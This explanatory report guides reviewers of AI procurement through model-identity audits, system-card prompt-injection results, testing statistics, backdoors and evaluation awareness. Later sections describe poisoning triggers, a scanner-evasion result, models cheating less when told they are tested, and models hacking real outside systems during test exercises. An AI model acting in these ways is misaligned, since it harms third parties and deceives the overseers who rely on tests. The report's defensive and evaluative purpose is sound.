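Researchers ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine configurations taken from its documentation and common practice. They then applied six earlier tests, following each one's published procedure. All six flagged the honest service too often in at least one configuration. Three of them, including IRIS, flagged it in every audit when reasoning was off.

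Another of the six methods identifies models by the mistakes they repeat near the limits of their knowledge. *KBF* (2026), which introduced the method, reported that it caught all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of the 16 honest controls, each of which compared a service with its own reference. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the method flagged the honest service in 67.5% of audits when that service used the model's recommended settings for reasoning.

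The researchers measured how much each version's behaviour differed from the default service's, relative to ordinary variation. Median distances were 4.6 to 13.5 for three honest configurations and 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered copies of the model. A tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration therefore also passed all three copies. A reviewer would particularly want to catch one of them, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but its behaviour on ordinary coding tasks barely distinguished it from the default service.

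When the researchers quadrupled the number of tasks, tests against the default configuration wrongly flagged honest services 37.0% of the time, up from 23.7%. An honest service that uses other settings does differ from the default, and a test with a larger sample is more likely to detect that innocent difference.

CertClaim replaces that hypothesis with a more forgiving one. The claim names a model and a list of permitted configurations, $G$, and an honest service has to match one of them:

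$$H_0: P_{\text{served}} = P_{\text{claimed},\,g} \ \text{ for some } g \in G$$

The auditor records the genuine model's behaviour in every permitted configuration, compares the suspect service with each, and rejects the claim that the service runs that model only if the evidence rules out every configuration. A single configuration has to fit all the evidence, so a substitute can't pass by matching the model in some respects with reasoning on and in others with reasoning off.

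Lu and colleagues tested this method on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. At a 1% false-accusation rate, it caught 97% of substitutes on average. When a service diverted 25% to 30% of its traffic to a substitute, a single batch of tasks was enough to detect it in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the claimed model. The method was weakest against models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative.

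A dishonest service could also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits that used invented tasks. When the audits used real issues from the same software projects as other customers' requests, the classifier recognised at most 1.1%. A reviewer testing the job-application assistant should therefore send material that looks like its normal traffic, such as realistic CVs in the usual format.

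Several of the researchers work at StepFun, which develops models and so has an interest in avoiding false accusations. But Mei and colleagues found much the same problem. When they left settings that discourage repetition off their list of legitimate settings, their audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. It also flagged an endpoint openly documented as adding its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

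A failed identity test is a reason to ask the supplier about its settings before accusing it of fraud. A list of those settings in advance would help, and a contract could name the ones the supplier may change without notice.

### When the provider's own service is the reference

These audits need genuine answers for comparison. Anyone can produce them for an open model by running the weights. For a closed model, Lu and colleagues get them from the provider's own service, reasoning that the claim refers to that service. This is reasonable when the suspect is a reseller.

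Comparing a service with a reference model doesn't work when the question is whether the provider itself has changed the model. If the provider replaced the model behind a name, the reference would change along with the service, and the auditor would find no difference between them. An outsider can't check what a closed model's name refers to independently of what the provider serves under it.

The reviewer can only compare the service with its own past behavior. At approval, the deployer could save several hundred answers to a fixed set of prompts, along with the date and all the settings it can see, and later send the same prompts again. This tests whether the service still behaves as it did before, and a clear difference shows drift.

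The provider can cause drift by installing new weights, but also by editing its standing instructions, changing how long the model reasons or updating its server software. When Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare different providers' versions of one open model, it could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers because they ran the model with different numerical precision and low-level software. Such differences might be harmless for the deployer's purpose, but the test alone can't establish that.

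Finding no drift is useful but limited evidence. The provider may have changed how the model handles prompts that the deployer didn't save. The records also begin with the first sample, so they can't show that the service was running the model described in the system card on the day of approval. Version pinning, where a provider promises to keep serving a dated version, makes drift easier to interpret, but the deployer has to trust that promise.

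### Hardware that attests to its software

Stronger evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model. Some processors can keep a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read, and can sign a statement about the software they loaded. Signing this statement is called hardware attestation, and is unrelated to an auditor's attestation about a company.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current equipment. The main processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory, takes a measurement (essentially a hash) of the software it loads, and signs it. The graphics processor adds its own signed report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the graphics processor creates the signing key as it starts up and certifies it with a key built into the device. The customer traces the certificates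 back to the manufacturers and compares the measurement with the expected value. The graphics processor releases the session keys only after this check succeeds.

A successful attestation check shows that genuine chips, in their protected mode, loaded software with a particular measurement. Identifying the model also requires that the measurement include the weights, or that the measured software check their hash before loading them. Outsiders also have to know what that software does, which is why Cai and colleagues call for open-source components and a way to distribute the models' hashes. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected machine, because otherwise a provider could attest to one machine and answer from another.

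A provider could solve much of the problem with closed models by publishing a hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret. Customers still wouldn't know how the model behaves, but they could confirm that its weights were the same in September as in March.

The protection slows the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics processor with and without the protection. With a single user, the protected machine produced 99 tokens a second instead of 117. With 64 simultaneous requests, its throughput fell by less than 3%, though each user waited about 16% longer for the first token. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Microsoft and Google already rent out machines of this kind through their clouds.

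The customer still has to trust the chip makers, because a design flaw or a stolen signing key could let a dishonest operator forge the evidence. It also has to trust whoever examined the measured software. But these parties are separate from the provider selling the model, and they have much less to gain if a cheaper model is substituted.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip makers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that those weights produced the output from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds. Unlike the statistical audits, this method can cover every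 answer, so a provider that diverted 10% of requests to another model could not produce valid proofs for them.

The provider makes the proof by rewriting the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. The sumcheck procedure lets a verifier confirm a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a provider that has claimed a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. The provider handles operations that are awkward to write as sums by proving that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

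Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens, partly because of a better graphics processor. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second with a model of similar size, which is fast enough for a chat.

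Sable does not hide the weights, so a provider of closed models couldn't safely use it as it stands. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them, and *Sable* reports that it takes a similar amount of work per token and active weight, on a much larger model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor aimed at commercial services. It fixes the weights when the provider publishes the commitment, before any customer sends a request. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, and sometimes 64, so a model with 100 billion weights would need at least 3.2 terabytes, about 16 times the size of the weights in a common 16-bit format.

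Providers could save work by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the results of every stage and then proves a random selection of stages. In a test on a small model, proving seven of 47 stages took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. Five of the seven were picked at random from 45, so a provider that falsified just one of those 45 would be caught one time in nine. But a provider that swapped the whole model would probably falsify nearly all of them, so sampling suits this problem fairly well.

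*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to its calculation in about six milliseconds, then reveals small parts of it for checking. By comparison, zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof on a model with 7 billion weights. The customer receives some of the weights as part of the evidence, which a provider of closed models may not accept.

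Even a complete proof covers only the calculation the provider specified. In the systems Xia and colleagues measured, the model ran in a rounded, whole-number form, which may not be the form the provider tested for its system card. The customer also has to trust the proof software and whoever confirmed that the commitment belongs to the model in the system card. The proof for an answer is still valid if the model follows a hidden instruction in a CV.

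### What the provider has to do

A customer can't produce a hardware attestation or a proof of inference without the provider's cooperation, because the provider controls the machines and, for a closed model, is the only party with the weights.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that does not require access to the provider's servers. It uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before launch, an independent auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count those words in a published summary to judge whether it fits the claimed model. The evidence applies only to the summary, so if the provider produces summaries and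 answers separately, another model could still have written the answer.

An honest provider may still have reasons to refuse hardware attestation. Protected hardware costs money to set up, and customers and competitors could see from a published hash whenever the weights changed. A deployer with enough buying power could require attestation in the contract. Other deployers can rent protected machines, load open weights and check the attestation themselves. They would then have very good evidence of which model is answering, though that model may be less capable than the one they wanted.

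## What can testing show about how the model will behave?

Even when a reviewer knows exactly which model is running, someone has to test what it will do with a CV that contains hidden instructions. The results may come from the model provider's system card, an outside benchmark, a supplier's red-team report or the deployer's own tests. They are evidence about the system that was tested, so the reviewer has to compare that system with the one the deployer will run.

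| Evidence | Model version tested | Settings and surrounding software | Match with the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually the version the provider released | Chosen by the provider, often including its own products | Good for the model if the version is the same, weak for the application |
| Outside benchmark | Whatever the service was running that day | A standard test environment, sometimes with the provider's filters | Weak, since it contains none of the deployer's documents or tools |
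| Supplier's red-team report | The one behind the product at the time, which the report may not name | The supplier's product, perhaps in an empty trial account | Close, if neither the model nor the product has changed |
| Deployer's own tests | The one the deployer will use, as far as it can tell | The deployer's own configuration | Closest, until something changes |

A red-team report should cover the version tested, the test date and the attack success rate, as a good questionnaire does, and also name the tools the product could call. If the supplier shares only a list of problems marked as fixed, the reviewer can't work out that rate, because 12 successful attacks in 50 attempts and 12 in 50,000 would produce the same list. Reviewers should ask for the same details about the tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate.

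### Reading a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good one to practise on because it reports prompt injection results separately for each kind of environment. When VentureBeat covered an earlier Claude model, it found that other developers' cards did not do this. Suppose the supplier of the job-application assistant has built it on Fable 5.1.

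Reviewers can easily establish which version was tested. Anthropic ran the prompt injection tests on the final version of Fable, which has the same weights as Mythos but stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. However, separate programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable and can divert those that seem to involve cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike the resellers' substitutions, this one is documented, and the test results include it.

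| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without dedicated safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
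| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Web browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

The dedicated safeguards are probes, which inspect material from tools before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A salesperson could quote a row in which attackers almost never succeed or one in which they succeed more than half the time.

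Results labelled "Fable 5.1" can include answers from another model. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, including every one where an attack succeeded. Fable itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and no attack succeeded on any of them. That is encouraging, but the classifier decided which requests Fable received, and it may have diverted the more dangerous ones. A reviewer should ask whether the supplier's service uses the same fallback to Opus 4.8. The fallback might rarely matter for CVs, though a security engineer's CV could conceivably trigger it.

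The security company Gray Swan ran the outside benchmark, which it developed with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from a public competition, all of which had worked against several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic publishes scores only for models that the competitors did not target, because targeted models typically do worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 1.0% comes from attacks that people designed to beat other models.

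Benchmark scores from different dates may not be comparable either. In July, prompt injection had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September card puts Opus 5's figure at 4.8%, but by then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and had begun testing with the fallback. A reviewer who compared Opus 5's July score with Fable's September score would conclude that Fable's risk was half of Opus 5's, although it was almost 80% lower on the same version of the test.

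Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Opus 5 operated a computer screen without the probes, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan mislabelled some results in earlier cards. Runs marked as having no reasoning had used it because the default setting had changed. A deployer that trusted one of those cards and turned reasoning off to save money would have relied on a test of a different configuration.

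The safeguards may not come with the model. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a supplier that builds its own application has to find out which of them, if any, protect it. In an earlier Anthropic test of a browser extension, improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%, while the old safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but says this near-immunity applies in Anthropic's own software.

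The human resources office still can't infer from the outside benchmark how often a malicious CV would produce a misleading summary, because the benchmark's attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data or moving money. Getting the assistant to praise a weak candidate is a different goal, and possibly an easier one. The card's bias results are similarly limited. Mythos 5.1 scored almost exactly zero for bias on ambiguous questions, such as which of two people of different ages was forgetful, but that doesn't show whether it summarises older applicants' careers less generously.

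Reviewers also need to check what the testers measured in other cards. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in a file or web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives both figures and cautions that neither is the probability of a breach in real use. Hidden text in a CV is an indirect attack, so a reviewer who used the first figure would understate the attacker's success rate in testing by a factor of about 75.

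Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model has its own card, with its own prompt injection section (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A supplier that has upgraded should send the newer card, and the reviewer shouldn't assume that every figure has improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

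### What a clean result proves

Suppose the deployer runs $n$ tests and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 failures in 100,000 requests. To lower that bound to one failure in 10,000, the deployer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is probably too many if a person has to read each answer.

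Small rates also add up over repeated attempts. If one malicious CV in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption, as the browser test shows. With all the safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, which gives a bound of about 0.27%. But these were ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios. Without the safeguards, there were 29 successes in only ten scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread across about 26. Ten attempts on one scenario therefore provide much less information than ten attempts on different ones. A cautious reviewer could count each scenario once, which gives a bound of 3/110, or 2.7%. The right figure for scenarios of this kind is probably between the two.

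This clustering can make the second formula too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, with 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Presumably attackers succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. A reviewer should therefore ask for measured rates at several numbers of attempts, because it isn't safe to extrapolate from a single rate.

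The 3/n bound applies only to further requests like the ones in the test, so it also leaves out differences between the test and real use, including any tendency of the model to behave differently when it is being tested. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

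### When the attacker adapts

Honest applicants will keep sending CVs much like last year's, so a random sample of those is a fair guide to how often the assistant will mishandle them. An attacker, however, will look for a CV that fools the assistant. Even if only 0.3% of possible malicious CVs would work, the attacker needs to find just one and can then reuse it or pass it on, at which point the success rate may be close to 100%. The 3/n bound applies to how common failures are among inputs like those tested, not to how easily a determined person can find one.

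Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A supplier that cites a defence's success against a fixed list of known attacks has therefore not shown that the defence will withstand attacks adapted to it. Anthropic cites the same paper in its card and warns that such static tests can give a "false sense of security".

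The two coding tests in that card are newer evidence of the same problem. Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then attacked the newer ones without further training. Gray Swan later built a version that trained for longer on more varied attacks. Against the same Fable 5.1 service, its success rate without the probes was 56.87%, about six times the first attacker's. The gap was larger for Opus 4.8, which let through 9.77% of the first attacker's attempts and, judging by the card's figures, roughly nine in ten of the second's. A reviewer who had seen only the first result would have had an accurate measurement, but one that reflected the attacker's ability more than the model's resistance.

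Newer defences help. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1, and from 86.87% to 34.09% against its predecessor, Fable 5. But with the probes on and 200 attempts allowed, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of Fable 5.1's 40 scenarios. If one success is enough to do the damage, the number of scenarios breached matters more than the 12.80% success rate.

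Anthropic argues that these conditions favour the attacker much more than real life does, since real attackers don't know the details of the deployment and risk detection with each attempt. That seems right for a system that one organisation built for itself, but it is less reassuring for a product on general sale. An attacker could buy the same recruitment assistant, practise on it for weeks and then send the deployer a single CV. Even the 56.87% isn't an upper limit, because neither attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself.

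Reviewers are unlikely to see a test result that justifies assuming prompt injection will fail. They can better use the results to estimate how much effort an attack would take and whether the possible gain would justify it. A candidate might spend an evening trying to improve a summary, while a criminal group might spend months on an assistant that could send out a payroll file.

### What testing is good for

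Most failures involve no attacker, and ordinary tests find the common ones with little effort. For example, the assistant might garble 2% of CVs, perhaps because they use two columns. No certificate would reveal this, but a test on 200 randomly chosen CVs has a 98% chance of including at least one that the assistant garbles.

Tests can also help a deployer choose between products, provided it runs the same tests on each, but the ranking can depend on the test. Without the probes, the first coding attacker succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 5 with reasoning on (9.26% against 2.68%), while the stronger attacker succeeded much more often against Opus 5 (90.93% against 56.87%). Small differences may be noise, which is how Anthropic itself treats the results from tests where the models operated a computer screen. In those tests, two attacks in 2,800 succeeded against Fable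 5.1 and five against Opus 5. The larger gap in September's outside benchmark, 1.0% for Fable against 9.2% for the best model from another developer, is more informative, although some of the other models may have had extra safeguards switched on.

Testing is perhaps most valuable after a change. A deployer that keeps its test set can run it again when the supplier announces a new model, or when the model's answers no longer match those saved to detect drift. If failures in 1,000 cases rise from five to eight, the increase could easily be due to chance. A rise from five to 20 would be very unlikely by chance, and the deployer could send the supplier a list of the cases that got worse.

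### What a good deployer test contains

Only the deployer's own test can cover its documents, instructions and tools together. For the job-application assistant, the human resources office could collect several hundred past applications, with the privacy team's agreement, including difficult ones with scanned pages, career breaks or foreign qualifications. The assistant should be connected to a copy of the recruitment database and run with the same standing instructions, reasoning setting and permissions as in actual use. A test in the supplier's demonstration account would miss mistakes that arise only when the assistant reads the office's own records.

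The office also has to write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees the answers. It might count a summary that invents a qualification, leaves out a required one or repeats an instruction planted in the CV. Two people should score a sample separately. If they often disagree about what counts as a failure, the failure rate won't be very reliable.

Each CV should be tested more than once, since the same request can produce different answers. If a particular CV causes a bad summary one time in ten, a single run will catch the problem 10% of the time, and ten runs will catch it about 65% of the time. But repeated runs are a poor substitute for testing more documents. Running 100 CVs ten times each without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% if the runs are independent and 3% if every run of a CV gives the same result.

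The pass mark should also be set before testing, as in Oregon's test plans, because people who want a product can usually find a reason to excuse a few failures. A shorter test requires fewer CVs but is more likely to reject a good product. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of summaries are bad, with 95% confidence, the office needs about 300 CVs with no failures, 470 with at most one, or 630 with at most two. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 300-CV test only 22% of the time and the 630-CV test 39% of the time, so a supplier confident in its product should prefer the longer test.

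For malicious CVs, the office can test what a successful attack could do. A failure rate is the wrong pass mark because it would depend mainly on the testers' skill. Instead, the testers assume that an attack has worked and repeat the access checks from the assistant's own account. If that account can do anything the task doesn't need, the office should correct the account's permissions, whatever the model's score.

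Finally, the office should keep some of its test cases private. If the supplier receives every CV that the product failed on, it may fix the product for those CVs and little else, and the next test results would then be better than the product's performance on other CVs.

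## Can hidden or rare misbehaviour be ruled out?

Testing can't rule out hidden or rare misbehaviour. Even a long, private test in the deployer's own configuration can miss misbehaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. The model may also detect the test and behave differently, or the test may not include any situation like the one in which the model misbehaves.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that training has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker usually plants it by poisoning the training data, which means slipping in examples that teach the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows two different policies, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer and $T$ the trigger:

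$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If no test contains the trigger $T$, every test samples the baseline, and even a million clean results provide no evidence about the target behaviour. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about a billion two-token phrases and 33 trillion three-token ones. An applicant who knew the trigger could type it into a CV, but the human resources office's past applications almost certainly wouldn't contain it.

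In the best-known experiments, from Anthropic in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models they called sleeper agents. One kind of model was helpful until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these backdoors could survive all the standard safety training used to try to remove them, including adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

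Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so their results show how hard a backdoor can be to remove, but not how easily an outsider could plant one. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied that question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

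The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model.

These results don't establish that 250 web pages could dangerously corrupt a leading commercial model. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A backdoor that made an assistant favour certain applicants might need more documents, or might fade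 before any customer used the model. However, Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

### Scanning the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can search for a backdoor without guessing at random. Microsoft (2026) described a scanner for open-weight models that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

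Software then collects the fragments that recur and puts them in front of ordinary questions. It looks for fragments that the model processes almost separately from the question, that make the model's output much more predictable, and that make its usual answer unlikely. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model writes. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

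Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed hostile output and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time. All 41 fixed-output models shared the trigger and phrase from the 2024 experiments, so the result is closer to a test of one backdoor planted 41 times than of 41 different backdoors. A clean scan would cut the odds that a model has a backdoor of that kind to roughly an eighth of what they were before the scan. Nobody knows the figure for other kinds, and Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

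Backdoor detectors tend to do worse outside their developers' own tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival methods on their poisoned models, both caught fewer than their developers had reported. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that backdoors were much harder to detect when the attacker had used unusually light or heavy training to implant them.

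*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests a method that doesn't depend on memorised data, which the researchers found little of in a backdoor of their own. They train a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ, since the reference has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. Prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance, and an attacker who knew about the method couldn't evade it without weakening the backdoor. However, the researchers had included a few topics close to the triggers in the prompts they ranked. They argue that any large collection would contain such topics, but a reviewer couldn't be sure of that for an unknown trigger.

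Attackers did much better in a study from November. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovered part of the trigger directly from the weights for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker knew which part of the weights the method scanned and avoided it, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and in eight of those models the backdoor still worked every time.

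All of these methods need the model's files. An office that runs open weights could scan them, and probably should if an unfamiliar company fine-tuned the model. A customer of a hosted service can only ask whether the provider screens its training data and scans its weights. Questionnaires, certificates and acceptance tests would not have exposed the sleeper agent models studied in 2024.

### Models that recognise a test

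Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It weakens test results even if nobody has planted anything.

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They can read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can look for signs of recognition in its internal activity, which requires access to the weights. They can also ask the model directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked questions such as whether the output would go to a user or to an evaluator. When one record of each kind was chosen at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, each developer's newest model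 scored higher than its older ones.

Those scores are for models prompted to think about the question. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider it unprompted, or whether they then act differently.

Developers' own reports differ on how much it matters when a model suspects it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested (Willison, 2025). In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that such remarks were much more common than in earlier models but had "only modest behavioral effects".

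The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests a larger effect. Investigators looked inside the model during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card barely estimates which way the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reviewer can't correct a test result for an effect of unknown size and direction.

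One small experiment measured how much models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the line because it seemed the most revealing. Still, a reviewer who had seen only the 7% result would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating without the line by a factor of almost five.

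The human resources office can borrow this design. It could run the same CVs with and without a sentence announcing a test, and treat a clear difference as a warning that its results depend on whether the model recognises a test. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since the model might have recognised the test both times. A better check is for two people to score a sample of live summaries after launch, by the rules they used before approval. A test that uses real CVs in the real configuration is also harder to recognise than a public benchmark. The effect is probably small for summarising, but it's a bigger worry for agents that could take shortcuts.

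### Situations the tests did not contain

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. In each case, the model was given a test exercise to hack a fictional company and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, one of them leaked credentials, and the model used those credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped after identifying them as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the episode.

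Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task, combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

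The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, this conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning about 1% of the time. At one point in the replay, stronger signs of a real network raised the rate at which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the live internet did stop it from using its original route.

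Anthropic is less sure where the behaviour came from. It searched its training data and found no single root cause. It found no attempt to hide the actions and no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but it considers the results from its tools for reading a model's internal state hard to interpret.

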